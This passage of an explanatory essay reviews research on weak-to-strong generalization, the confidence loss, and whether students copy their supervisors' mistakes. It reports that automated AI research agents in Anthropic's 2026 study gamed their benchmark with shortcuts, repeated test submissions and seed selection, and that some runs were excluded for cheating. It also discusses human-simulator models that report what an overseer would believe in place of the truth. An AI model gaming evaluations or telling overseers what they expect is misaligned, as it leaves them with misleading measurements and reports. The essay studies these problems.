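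Gains in vision are also unreliable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) repeated the procedure with a supervisor that labelled data different from its training data. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

For language models, there is direct evidence that the gain depends on pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the experiment on hundreds of partly trained versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. Students from early in pretraining failed to beat their supervisors but later ones succeeded, and the change was abrupt enough for the researchers to call it a phase transition. Success also correlated with how far the model represented concepts as directions in its activations.

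They explain this with a simplified mathematical model. Each question is a list of d numbers, x, and the correct answer depends only on how far x points along some direction v\*. The supervisor uses a direction that is somewhat off. The student has its own direction w, which training adjusts to match the supervisor's labels. If w starts out random, its overlap with v\* is only about 1/√d. For the difficult kind of task they study, this is too little for training to build on, even with correct labels. Pretraining helps by starting w near v\*. There, the gradient of the student's loss on the weak labels satisfies

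⟨∇L(w), w − v\*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v\*‖² − φ‖w − v\*‖

In this formula, μ measures how strongly the correct part of the labels pulls the student towards v\*, and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can push it away. As long as the distance from w to v\* is greater than φ/μ, the right-hand side is positive, and training on the flawed labels tends to move the student towards the correct direction. Once the student gets that close, the supervisor's bias stops further progress.

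Yao and colleagues call v\* the ground truth, but the proof does not depend on this interpretation. If v\* were instead the direction that predicts a careful annotator's answers, and pretraining had placed the student near it, the same inequality would hold and the student would become a better simulator of the annotator. The experiments on Pythia and OLMo do not distinguish between these interpretations either, because more pretraining on human text improves both a model's knowledge of the world and its knowledge of what people say, and either could account for the gain.

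### Anthropic's automated researchers

In Anthropic's study of April 2026, AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, up from 0.23 for the best result of tuning by hand. That near-perfect score is a good case to test against these possibilities. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Wen and colleagues gave each agent its own workspace, a loosely worded research direction and access to a forum for sharing results. A remote server held the test labels and returned a PGR for each submission. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

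The answer key consists largely of filtered human preferences. The training data and half of the test data came from two collections, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair of replies on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". They kept the three closest ratings and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. *HelpSteer2* (2024) also kept only the three most similar of up to five ratings.

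This filtering greatly raises measured agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a Cohen's kappa of 0.389 among individual HelpSteer2 annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After filtering, Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the HelpSteer2 preferences and 0.890 for their own. Filtering by agreement removes disputed cases and mistakes made by a single annotator, but it keeps any mistake that most annotators make. Those shared mistakes are also the easiest to predict, so they are the most likely to reward a simulator of the annotators. Nobody has published a count of how many remain.

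The other half of the test data includes some questions with a more factual answer key. In the chat section of *RM-Bench* (2024), each pair consists of an answer from GPT-4o and a version of it with deliberate factual errors. People checked that the first was correct and that the second contained the errors, which left 183 pairs. A student that does well on these pairs is tracking facts, or at least what a careful fact-checker would say about them. Wen and colleagues report a PGR that combines this part of the test with the preference data, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

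The agents' methods differ in detail, but several rely heavily on what the strong model already represents. One that reached 0.93 first shows the student each pair of replies in both orders. Without using labels, it then searches the student's internal activations for a direction along which the two verdicts are consistent, so that if A beats B with probability p in one order, B beats A with probability 1 − p in the other. The weak labels determine which end of the direction means "better", and the method gives more weight to training examples on which the direction and the weak label agree. After a short round of ordinary training, it makes random changes to the student's parameters and favours those that make the student's answers more confident and more consistent across the two orders. Finally, it combines the answers of 16 students.

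Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, prompts the untrained strong model to pick the better reply, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each kind of example and combines the strong model's answers with the weak labels by Bayes' rule. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the combined label follows the strong model's answers. The student trains on these labels, and the method repeats the estimate twice with the student's new answers. A third method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representations, for instance because examples it represents similarly have the same label.

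All of this makes it implausible that the student simply simulates its supervisor, but it is much weaker evidence that the student is a direct translator. A person who prefers A to B also ranks B below A, so a good prediction of that person's choices would pass the consistency test as easily as a belief would. When a model that learned from human text picks the better of two replies, it may be using its own view of them or its prediction of what people would choose.

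A student can also score well without being either kind of reporter. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the student choose it without consulting the supervisor. On the coding task, agents grouped the programs by which language model had written them and learned which groups contained the most errors. The same patterns held on harder problems, so testing on those problems did not expose the shortcuts. Other agents trained many copies of a student with different random seeds, kept the copy with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.

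The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They used the chat task for the main competition because it was the hardest to game. But the agents could submit as many times as they liked, and Wen and colleagues concede that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from choosing methods that happened to do well on that test. Burns and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem in 2023. They checked their methods against the answer key many times during development, but held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

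New tasks are a better check. Wen and colleagues took two of the methods that the agents had found on chat data and applied them to maths and code, changing only their settings. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the best result from hand tuning. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's reliance on the strong model's untrained verdicts, which were much poorer for code.

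The maths result is the most informative of these, because whether a solution is correct does not depend on taste. A student cannot reach 0.94 there by learning which style of reply people like, but it could do so by predicting the verdict of a competent maths marker, who is nearly always right about such problems.

The method based on Bayes' rule brought Claude Sonnet 4 no clear improvement, gaining 0.5 points on a test of chat helpfulness. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full account says it is the one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. According to Wen and colleagues, the underlying model's preferences between replies were too faint to correct the weak labels. They had asked it only to answer A or B, and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether large models can surpass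 their supervisors, but it does confirm that a high PGR can depend on the particular models and data that produced it.

### When the PGR is close to 1

A PGR of 1 in the invented example would mean that the student matches the key on 920 questions, as the ceiling does. Since the supervisor matches it on only 700, the student must have corrected at least 220 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes and repeated at most 80. This is strong evidence that the student does not mainly copy its supervisor. But a PGR of 1 does not even establish that the student and the ceiling give the same answers. Each misses 80 questions, so they could disagree on as many as 160.

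The ceiling is also specific to one set of correct labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares several ways to train reward models on weak labels. With the best method, ANCHOR, students averaged 0.11 points above the ceiling on preference data from the same source as their training data, so their PGR was slightly over 1. The ceiling is evidently not a strict limit on what the strong model can do. But on preference data from other sources, the same students averaged 5.45 points below a model trained on correct labels from those sources.

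Weak supervision caused very little of that shortfall. A model trained on *correct* labels from the original source fell short by 5.22 points, which leaves only about 0.2 points attributable to the weak labels. The students therefore learned from the weak labels nearly everything they would have learned from correct ones, including whatever was peculiar to that source. That peculiarity might be the taste of a particular group of raters, or the shortfall may have arisen because the students had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of question.

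In its summary of the April study, Anthropic suggests that weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains could train AI systems to evaluate "fuzzier" research, for which no answer key exists. A direct translator would be valuable there because it would report problems that human experts had missed, whereas a simulator of those experts would miss them too, even if its PGR on every earlier task had been just as high. Telling the two apart requires questions that the experts are known to get wrong but to which the model has learned the right answers.

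Anthropic's next study of automated researchers again used problems with an answer key. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy, and excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. They contrast these faults with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. They warn that an automated researcher's errors on such tasks can go undetected because the people judging its work may also be wrong.

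## Do strong students copy their supervisor's mistakes, and why only in part?

Strong students repeat many of their supervisor's mistakes, though usually far from all of them. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many, because a student that corrects many mistakes but adds new ones can have the same accuracy as a student that corrects fewer and adds none.

On questions with two possible answers, three numbers describe what happens. Let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy, *r* the share of the supervisor's right answers that the student also gives, and *s* the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student repeats. The student is right when it agrees with a right answer or disagrees with a wrong one, so

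student accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − s)

student-supervisor agreement = a·r + (1 − a)·s

A student that copies everything has r = s = 1, so its accuracy equals a. A student that is always right has r = 1 and s = 0, so its agreement with the supervisor also equals a.

Suppose a = 0.70, r = 0.95 and s = 0.50, and there are 1,000 questions. The student keeps 665 of the supervisor's 700 right answers and gets the other 35 wrong. It corrects 150 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes and repeats the other 150. Its accuracy is 0.665 + 0.15 = 0.815, and its agreement with the supervisor is also 0.815, because it repeats exactly half of the mistakes. If it repeated more than half, agreement would be higher than accuracy.

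Other students could reach the same accuracy while copying more or less:

| r | Right answers spoiled | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes repeated | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 115 | 185 | 0.815 | 0.885 |
| 0.95 | 35 | 150 | 150 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| 0.90 | 70 | 185 | 115 | 0.815 | 0.745 |

All three have the same PGR, whatever the strong ceiling is.

A student can repeat its supervisor's mistake without copying it. When a question has only two possible answers, two models that both get it wrong must give the same wrong answer. The strong ceiling, which never saw the weak labels, gives a rough idea of how often the student would make the same mistakes on its own. If the supervisor got 300 questions wrong and the ceiling got 60 of those wrong too, a student that got 150 of them wrong would be repeating 90 more mistakes than its own limitations would explain. On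 a task with many possible answers, such as choosing a chess move, a shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying, because two models that err independently will often choose different wrong moves.

### What the experiments of 2023 found

Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors on every kind of task they studied. After plain training on weak labels, agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right. If agreement is higher than that, the student repeats more of the supervisor's mistakes than it makes new mistakes on questions the supervisor got right. In the example, it repeats 150 and makes 35 new ones. Burns and colleagues conclude that their students imitate some of the supervisor's errors. However,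 their plots of agreement don't include the strong ceiling, so they don't show how many of the shared mistakes the student would have made anyway.

How accuracy changes during training is better evidence of copying. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against the answer key often rose at first and then fell. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples that it sees repeatedly, can't explain the fall, which began well before the student had gone through the training data once. The student's own ignorance can't explain it either, because the student had been more accurate a little earlier. Most likely, the student was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new questions.

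To estimate how much this lowers performance, Burns and colleagues checked each student against the answer key during training and took its best score. Compared with the end of training, this raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. The method isn't usable in practice, because anyone with the answer key would not need a weak supervisor. A legitimate alternative is to stop when the student best predicts weak labels it has not trained on. On the language tasks, this was about 10 points worse than stopping with the answer key. Burns and colleagues note that these figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

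Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, because a larger network has more capacity to imitate and was trained to do so. Larger students agreed with the supervisor less often overall, and the difference was especially large on questions that the supervisor got wrong. The trend also appeared when the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to each answer. Overall agreement fell with student size on chess and reward modelling too.

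Part of the trend arises because larger models know more, so they make fewer mistakes of their own that happen to match the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues also suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when they have little data to learn from. They cite earlier work on distillation (training one network on another's predictions), which also found imitation surprisingly hard even for networks with enough capacity. Their measurements don't separate the two explanations, and both may be correct.

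Making imitation harder was not enough to make students more accurate. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at predicting those labels, but their final performance did not improve. Several standard regularization methods, including penalties on large weights and updates limited to a small number of directions, didn't help either. A student that stops imitating its supervisor improves only if the answers it gives instead are better than the supervisor's.

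### The confidence loss

The most successful method in the 2023 experiments on language tasks gives the student's own predictions a share in the training target. For a yes-or-no question x, let f(x) be the probability that the student gives to "yes", and f_w(x) the probability that the weak supervisor gives to it. The confidence loss is

L = (1 − α)·CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α·CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE stands for cross-entropy, which measures how badly a predicted probability fits a target. The first term rewards the student for matching the supervisor. The second rewards it for becoming more confident in its own predictions, because f̂(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The rounding threshold changes from batch to batch so that exactly half of the predictions count as "yes",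 which suits tasks where half of the correct answers are "yes".

The formula amounts to training the student on a mixture of the two answers. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.9. In plain training the target is 0.2, which pushes the student towards "no". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so the student can keep its answer with little penalty.

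With the confidence loss, the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and largest student rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly because students repeated fewer mistakes. In a handful of cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so by the formulas above these students repeated fewer than half of their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss also reduced the damage from training too long. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, using the answer key instead of the weak labels to choose when to stop raised PGR by about 15 points with plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it didn't help on every dataset.

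Burns and colleagues describe the extra term as pulling the student towards what the strong model "already internally knows", but the term is computed only from the student's output. It strengthens that output equally whether it expresses a belief or a confident prediction of what a careful annotator would write. In the SmartVault story, where a robber leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, a human simulator can be almost certain that a viewer would think the diamond was safe, so the confidence loss would reinforce its wrong answer.

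The rounding also amplifies guesses, since a student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 gets the same target as one that gives it 0.9, provided both are above the threshold. By the time the extra term has much weight, the student has already learned from the weak labels for a while, so its predictions are no longer those of the pretrained model. The gain from 25% to 80% therefore shows that large students often had better answers available than the ones their supervisor gave. This is good evidence against a simulator of the weak supervisor, but it doesn't favour a direct translator over a simulator of a better judge.

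### Removing the mistakes before training

Developers can also try to remove wrong labels before training the student. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident in, and found that this helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had more success with a filter based on the supervisor's internal activations. They trained a small network on a benchmark with known answers to predict from these activations whether an answer was correct, then applied it to other benchmarks of the same format.

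Their results with five sets of multiple-choice questions show that bad labels hold some students back much more than others. In one experiment, the supervisor had 0.6 billion parameters and answered 52.6% of the questions correctly. Its student, with 14 billion, scored 79.4% before any training, 86.0% after training on unfiltered weak labels and 87.0% after training on correct ones. The student must have been right on at least a third of all the questions while its supervisor was wrong, so it did not copy every mistake. In another family of models, unfiltered labels improved the smaller students by several points but barely helped the largest, which had 13 billion parameters. Its score rose from 73.8% to 74.7% with unfiltered labels, compared with 80.9% with filtered labels and 81.2% with correct ones.

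Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", the share of the improvement from training on correct labels that a method achieves. It starts from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's. For the student that went from 73.8% to 74.7%, recovery is only 12%. Its supervisor scored 43.1%, so the same figures give a PGR of 0.83, but the student already had a PGR of 0.81 before training on any weak labels. A strong student can thus be far ahead of its supervisor for reasons unrelated to how it responds to the labels.

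### Mistakes that the student cannot fit

Several mathematical theories explain how training on a supervisor's labels can produce a better model than the supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connect the gain to the student's failure to fit the labels. They consider tasks in which the answer is a number and measure the difference between two sets of answers by the average squared difference, written here as D. Their main result is

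D(student, truth) ≤ D(supervisor, truth) − D(student, supervisor)

They call the last quantity the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that fits the weak labels perfectly has a misfit of zero and does no better than its supervisor.

The result depends on three assumptions. The student must find the function that best fits the weak labels, out of those available to it. One of those functions must give the true answers. And the set of functions must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. The set is convex when developers freeze a network and train only its final linear layer.

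The proof is geometric and treats each function as a point, with the supervisor outside the student's set and the truth inside it. Training moves the student to the point in the set nearest to the supervisor. The angle between the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth can't be less than 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would stay inside the set and bring the student nearer to the supervisor. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which gives the inequality.

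Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for limited data and for a truth slightly outside the set. This version adds error terms that shrink as the data grow and the truth gets closer to the set. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

The inequality doesn't carry over directly to definite yes-or-no answers, because the set of answers must be convex and the average of "yes" and "no" is not an answer. In the example with 1,000 questions, the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student disagrees with it on 0.185 of the questions. The inequality would put the student's error at 0.115 or less, but the error is also 0.185, because in 35 of the disagreements the student was wrong and the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues also trained all the layers of their language models in the main experiments, so the theorem is a simplified account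 of those results and doesn't prove that they had to occur.

Like Yao and colleagues' proof about pretraining, this one applies just as well to a careful annotator's answers as to the truth. The only thing it assumes about the truth is that it lies in the student's set. If the annotator's answers lie there too, the same training brings the student closer than the supervisor to both the truth and the annotator's answers, by at least the misfit.

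Li and Cai (2026) note in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that later work has extended the misfit result beyond squared error. In their own model, the student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. It also loses any part of the right answer that it can't represent. It outperforms the supervisor if the error it filters out is larger than the part of the right answer it loses.

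In one of their examples, each question consists of three coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so its closest approximation is 2u + z.

- If the true answer is ½u + v, the supervisor was right to include v. The student's error is 4.25 and the supervisor's is 3.25, so the student is worse.
- If the true answer is −½u − v, the supervisor had v the wrong way round. The student's error is 8.25 and the supervisor's is 11.25, so the student is better.

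The student computes the same formula from the same labels in both cases, and only the correct answers differ. Li and Cai use the example to show that without correct labels, even unlimited data may not be enough to tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor. The example also shows that a gain need not reflect how the student arrives at its answers.

For classification, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a related explanation based on neighbouring examples. Suppose a supervisor mislabels a sarcastic film review but labels most similar reviews correctly. A student that treats similar reviews alike can't reproduce the mistake without also getting some of the neighbours wrong. Matching the one wrong label would make the student disagree with the supervisor on more reviews overall, so it gives the whole group the majority label. Treating similar examples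 alike also lets the student answer questions that the supervisor left unlabelled. It doesn't help when the supervisor is wrong about sarcastic reviews in general, because the neighbours then have wrong labels too.

### Gains without a stronger student

A student can outperform its supervisor without knowing anything more about the task. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show this in one of the simplest models, ridge regression, which fits a line or plane to data while penalizing large coefficients. If the penalty is too weak, the supervisor fits random noise in its training data. A student trained on the supervisor's labels with a suitable penalty shrinks the coefficients and removes some of that noise.

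The best penalty for the supervisor is the noise variance times the number of input dimensions, divided by the number of training examples. With 500 dimensions, 2,000 examples and a variance of 1, it is 0.25. Moniri and Hassani prove that a student can't outperform the supervisor in this way if the supervisor's penalty is at least this large. If the supervisor's penalty is smaller, a student can, but one with fewer examples than dimensions may need its own penalty to fall within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

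Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, remove even this difference between the two models. Their supervisor and student are linear models with the same features and the same training rule, without any penalty, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student can still do better than the supervisor because of a shortage of labels.

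Suppose the supervisor has 1,000 coefficients. If the student is trained on the supervisor's answers to 1,000 or more fresh questions, it can recover every coefficient and become an exact copy. If it is trained on only 400 answers, it can recover only the part of the supervisor that lies in a random 400-dimensional subspace. The student then loses some of what the supervisor gets right and some of what it gets wrong, but it tends to retain the directions along which the questions vary most. When the supervisor's errors lie mostly in the other directions, the student loses more of the errors than of what the supervisor gets right.

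Whether this produces a gain depends on the number of labels, the noise and how unevenly the questions vary. In some cases, any number of labels below the limit produces a gain, provided it is large enough relative to the number of coefficients. In others, the number of labels must reach a minimum or fall within one of two separate ranges. There is no gain if the questions vary equally in all directions.

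Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more features than the supervisor, which makes it stronger in the usual sense. Even then, the student in this model can outperform the supervisor only if it is short of either labels or features. When it has more than enough of both, it again copies the supervisor exactly and gains nothing from being stronger.

Such limits can have a large effect. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is random and whose strength depends on their width. For one class of targets, and under an assumption about the statistics of the features, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error to a tenth would reduce the student's to about a hundredth. For other targets, or if training stops at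 a different time, the student improves less on its supervisor or not at all.

### What the student brings from pretraining

These minimal models leave out what a large language model learned in pretraining, which is its main advantage. Moniri and Hassani add this in two ways. The first is a variant of their regression model in which pretraining has already pointed the student roughly towards the right answer, so the student's penalty is lighter on coefficients in that direction. If the direction is accurate enough, the student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty.

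Their other model is closer to the usual idea of eliciting knowledge. The correct answer is the sum of an easy part and a hard part, much as conversing in an unfamiliar language takes vocabulary and grammar as well as logical reasoning. The supervisor, trained from scratch, learns only the easy part, while the student already knows the hard part from pretraining on other tasks. Moniri and Hassani prove that after a single step of training on the supervisor's labels, the student has learned the easy part and kept the hard part. They warn that much more training on the same labels could make it forget the hard part, which would look like the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed.

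In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether students gain more from supervisors whose knowledge differs from their own. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 experiments, using the confidence loss. Before training, they measured how similar each pair's answers were. Their measure corrects for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of two-answer questions even if their errors are unrelated.

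The more alike the supervisor and student were, the smaller the gain, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but leaves most of the variation unexplained. They also point out that a correlation doesn't establish that the difference between the models causes the gain.

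Goel and colleagues next compared each student with its strong ceiling. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. It could not have copied these answers from the supervisor, so they attribute them to eliciting what the strong model already knew. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge it gained from the supervisor.

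The second figure probably overstates how much the supervisor taught. Two training runs of the same model usually differ on some hard questions, and on a two-answer question any change from a wrong answer produces the right one. Still, the average scores are consistent with the supervisor having taught the student something. The untrained students scored 75.1%, the supervisors 79.2%, the trained students 82.5% and the ceilings 86.3%. A student that correctly answered every question its supervisor or its ceiling got right would score 89.2%. So part of a gain may come from what a student learned from its supervisor, and that part would not be evidence of whether the student reports what it already believed.

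This source of improvement may be shrinking. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models from different developers and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy. A student that is already prone to the same mistakes as its supervisor can make them without copying.

### With enough labels, copying should win

From a Bayesian point of view, it is odd that students improve on their supervisors at all. A Bayesian learner shifts its confidence towards the hypotheses that best predict the labels. A model of the labeller can predict mistakes that a model of the right answers misses, as with the button presses in Yudkowsky's example. So a learner that gives the model of the labeller any initial weight will favour it after enough labels.

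Some invented numbers show how many labels it might take before simulating the supervisor becomes the better explanation. Suppose the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time. A learner that predicts the right answers and treats the errors as random noise needs about 0.88 bits per label on average to record which labels are wrong. A learner that simulates the supervisor exactly needs no bits per label, but it must first specify the supervisor. If that takes an extra million bits, the simulator needs fewer bits in total only after about 1.1 million labels. With 20,000 labels, it has saved only about 18,000 bits, so the true answers with random errors are by far the better explanation.

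A larger network's hypotheses don't automatically include an accurate simulation of a smaller network, so the student may have to be much stronger than the supervisor before this argument applies. Real training also isn't exact Bayesian inference. But Burns and colleagues also expect that, with infinite data, plain training should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Some evidence from language models supports this. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more labels from the supervisor eventually drove the gain towards zero, even when the student had a much greater capacity.

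The theories therefore attribute gains to something that keeps the student from copying, such as too few labels, a penalty on large coefficients, early stopping or features that can't represent the supervisor's errors. None of them includes a variable for what the student believes. Most assume that the student can learn the right answers, so a large gain is reasonable evidence that the strong model's features contain information about those answers. A direct translator and a simulator of a better judge could both use that information, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

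If a student surpasses its supervisor only because it can't predict the supervisor's mistakes, its advantage should shrink as those mistakes become easier to predict. Burns and colleagues saw this in a small experiment, where students that could simulate their supervisors perfectly improved very little on them. Human supervisors' mistakes may be easier to predict than those of small networks, because a language model's pretraining data contain many examples of human mistakes.

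## What happens when the supervisor is easy to predict?

A language model's pretraining text contains far more information about how people would answer a question than about how a particular small classifier would, so the model may predict people much better than it predicts the supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency. A future model will probably already have internal features for what people think and say, whereas GPT-4 may have had none that helped it imitate a model at GPT-2's level. They acknowledge that this difference may inflate their results, because a model can more easily avoid copying a supervisor that is hard to predict.

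"Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision" conjectures that if two students would do equally well with correct labels, but one is much better at predicting the weak labels, the better predictor will learn less from weak supervision. The paper tests this in an appendix by varying how easily a student can predict the supervisor's mistakes.

### A supervisor that the student contains

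Burns and colleagues designed one experiment so that the student could imitate its supervisor perfectly. They ran science questions from the SciQ dataset through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal representation of each question, a long list of numbers. Each supervisor was a linear probe that could use only the first *k* numbers in the list. Its student was a probe that could use more of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with correct answers, then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

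The students barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right. They didn't always agree, probably because the data were limited and the training lightly penalized large coefficients. The misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues suggests the same outcome, since there is no misfit when the student can represent its supervisor exactly.

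Burns and colleagues then made new labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves, because they could not learn to predict the random flips.

They also combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. A student with all the features ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. It had filtered out the noise and apparently kept the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

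A positive PGR rules out a perfect simulator of a fixed network, but it does not rule out a simulator of a person, because people have misconceptions and also make random slips. Suppose a person has misconceptions about 15% of a set of two-answer questions and knows the answer to the rest, but gives the opposite of their intended answer on a random 15% of all the questions. Their accuracy is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.745. A student that always predicts the intended answer scores 0.85. If the strong ceiling is 0.92, the student's PGR is 0.105 / 0.175, or 0.60, even though it repeats every misconception.

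Language models tend to match people's typical judgments better than individual ones. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models labelled the same texts as three human coders and generally agreed more with the coders' majority than with individual coders. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.08 higher on average when models were compared with the majority. A model that predicts the typical coder would produce this result, but so would one that reads the texts well, if the majority is right more often than a single coder.

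### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues next compared six sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same accuracy. One set came from the usual weak supervisor. For the others, they started from the answer key and flipped the labels of:

- random questions
- the longest questions, measured in characters
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the strong ceiling was least confident
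- the questions that the strong ceiling answered correctly with the most confidence

PGR varied widely between the sets, and the course of training differed too. With a real weak supervisor, students often improved at first and then began to learn its errors, as in the main experiments. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned the errors much faster. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

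The labels that are wrong on long questions are a simple example of how a student can know the answer without giving it. A student could fit them perfectly by working out the right answer and reversing it whenever the question is long. A direct translator would give the right answer to the long questions too, and training would penalize it for each of those answers.

Mathematical work also finds that equally accurate supervisors can produce students with very different accuracy. Li and Cai give an example with two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, and the only difference is whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly finds that the harmful errors occur where the weak model's blind spots overlap with the strong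 model's main representations. For a language model, common human misconceptions may well fall in this overlap, because representing them helps the model predict human text.

However, none of the artificial patterns realistically models human error. Burns and colleagues point out that it is trivial to choose errors that students generalize well from, such as random noise, and that this reveals little about learning from people.

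### Writing the supervisor's answer into the question

In the most extreme experiment, Burns and colleagues included the weak label in every prompt. They added either "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", depending on the weak supervisor's answer, and then asked what the student thought. The student could therefore match every training label by repeating the stated opinion.

| | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
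|---|---|---|
| Plain training | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With plain training, the gain disappeared. The confidence loss still produced a real gain on several tasks, but its average gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A likely reason is that a student can learn to repeat a visible answer before the loss's extra term has much weight. The student's confident prediction is then the supervisor's answer, and the extra term reinforces it.

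The collapse shows that students will stop using knowledge they would otherwise have used if they can see the supervisor's answer during training. But copying a visible answer takes no understanding of the person who gave it, so the collapse is a poor model of predicting a human. In the earlier example, simulating the supervisor took an extra million bits and became the better explanation only after about 1.1 million labels. If a rule for copying the visible answer took an extra 100 bits, about 114 labels would be enough. Predicting a human overseer would presumably take somewhere between 100 and a million extra bits, and the predictions would sometimes be wrong.

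Removing the sentence from the test questions would help distinguish copying from simulation. A student that had learned only to repeat the stated opinion could no longer do so and might use its own knowledge instead, while a simulator would continue to predict the supervisor.

EleutherAI repeated the main experiment with open models, but not these experiments. In the closest recent work, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways to draw out a model's knowledge without labels for the target task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a remark that a professor favoured one of the two. They chose the professor's answer at random, regardless of which solution was correct.

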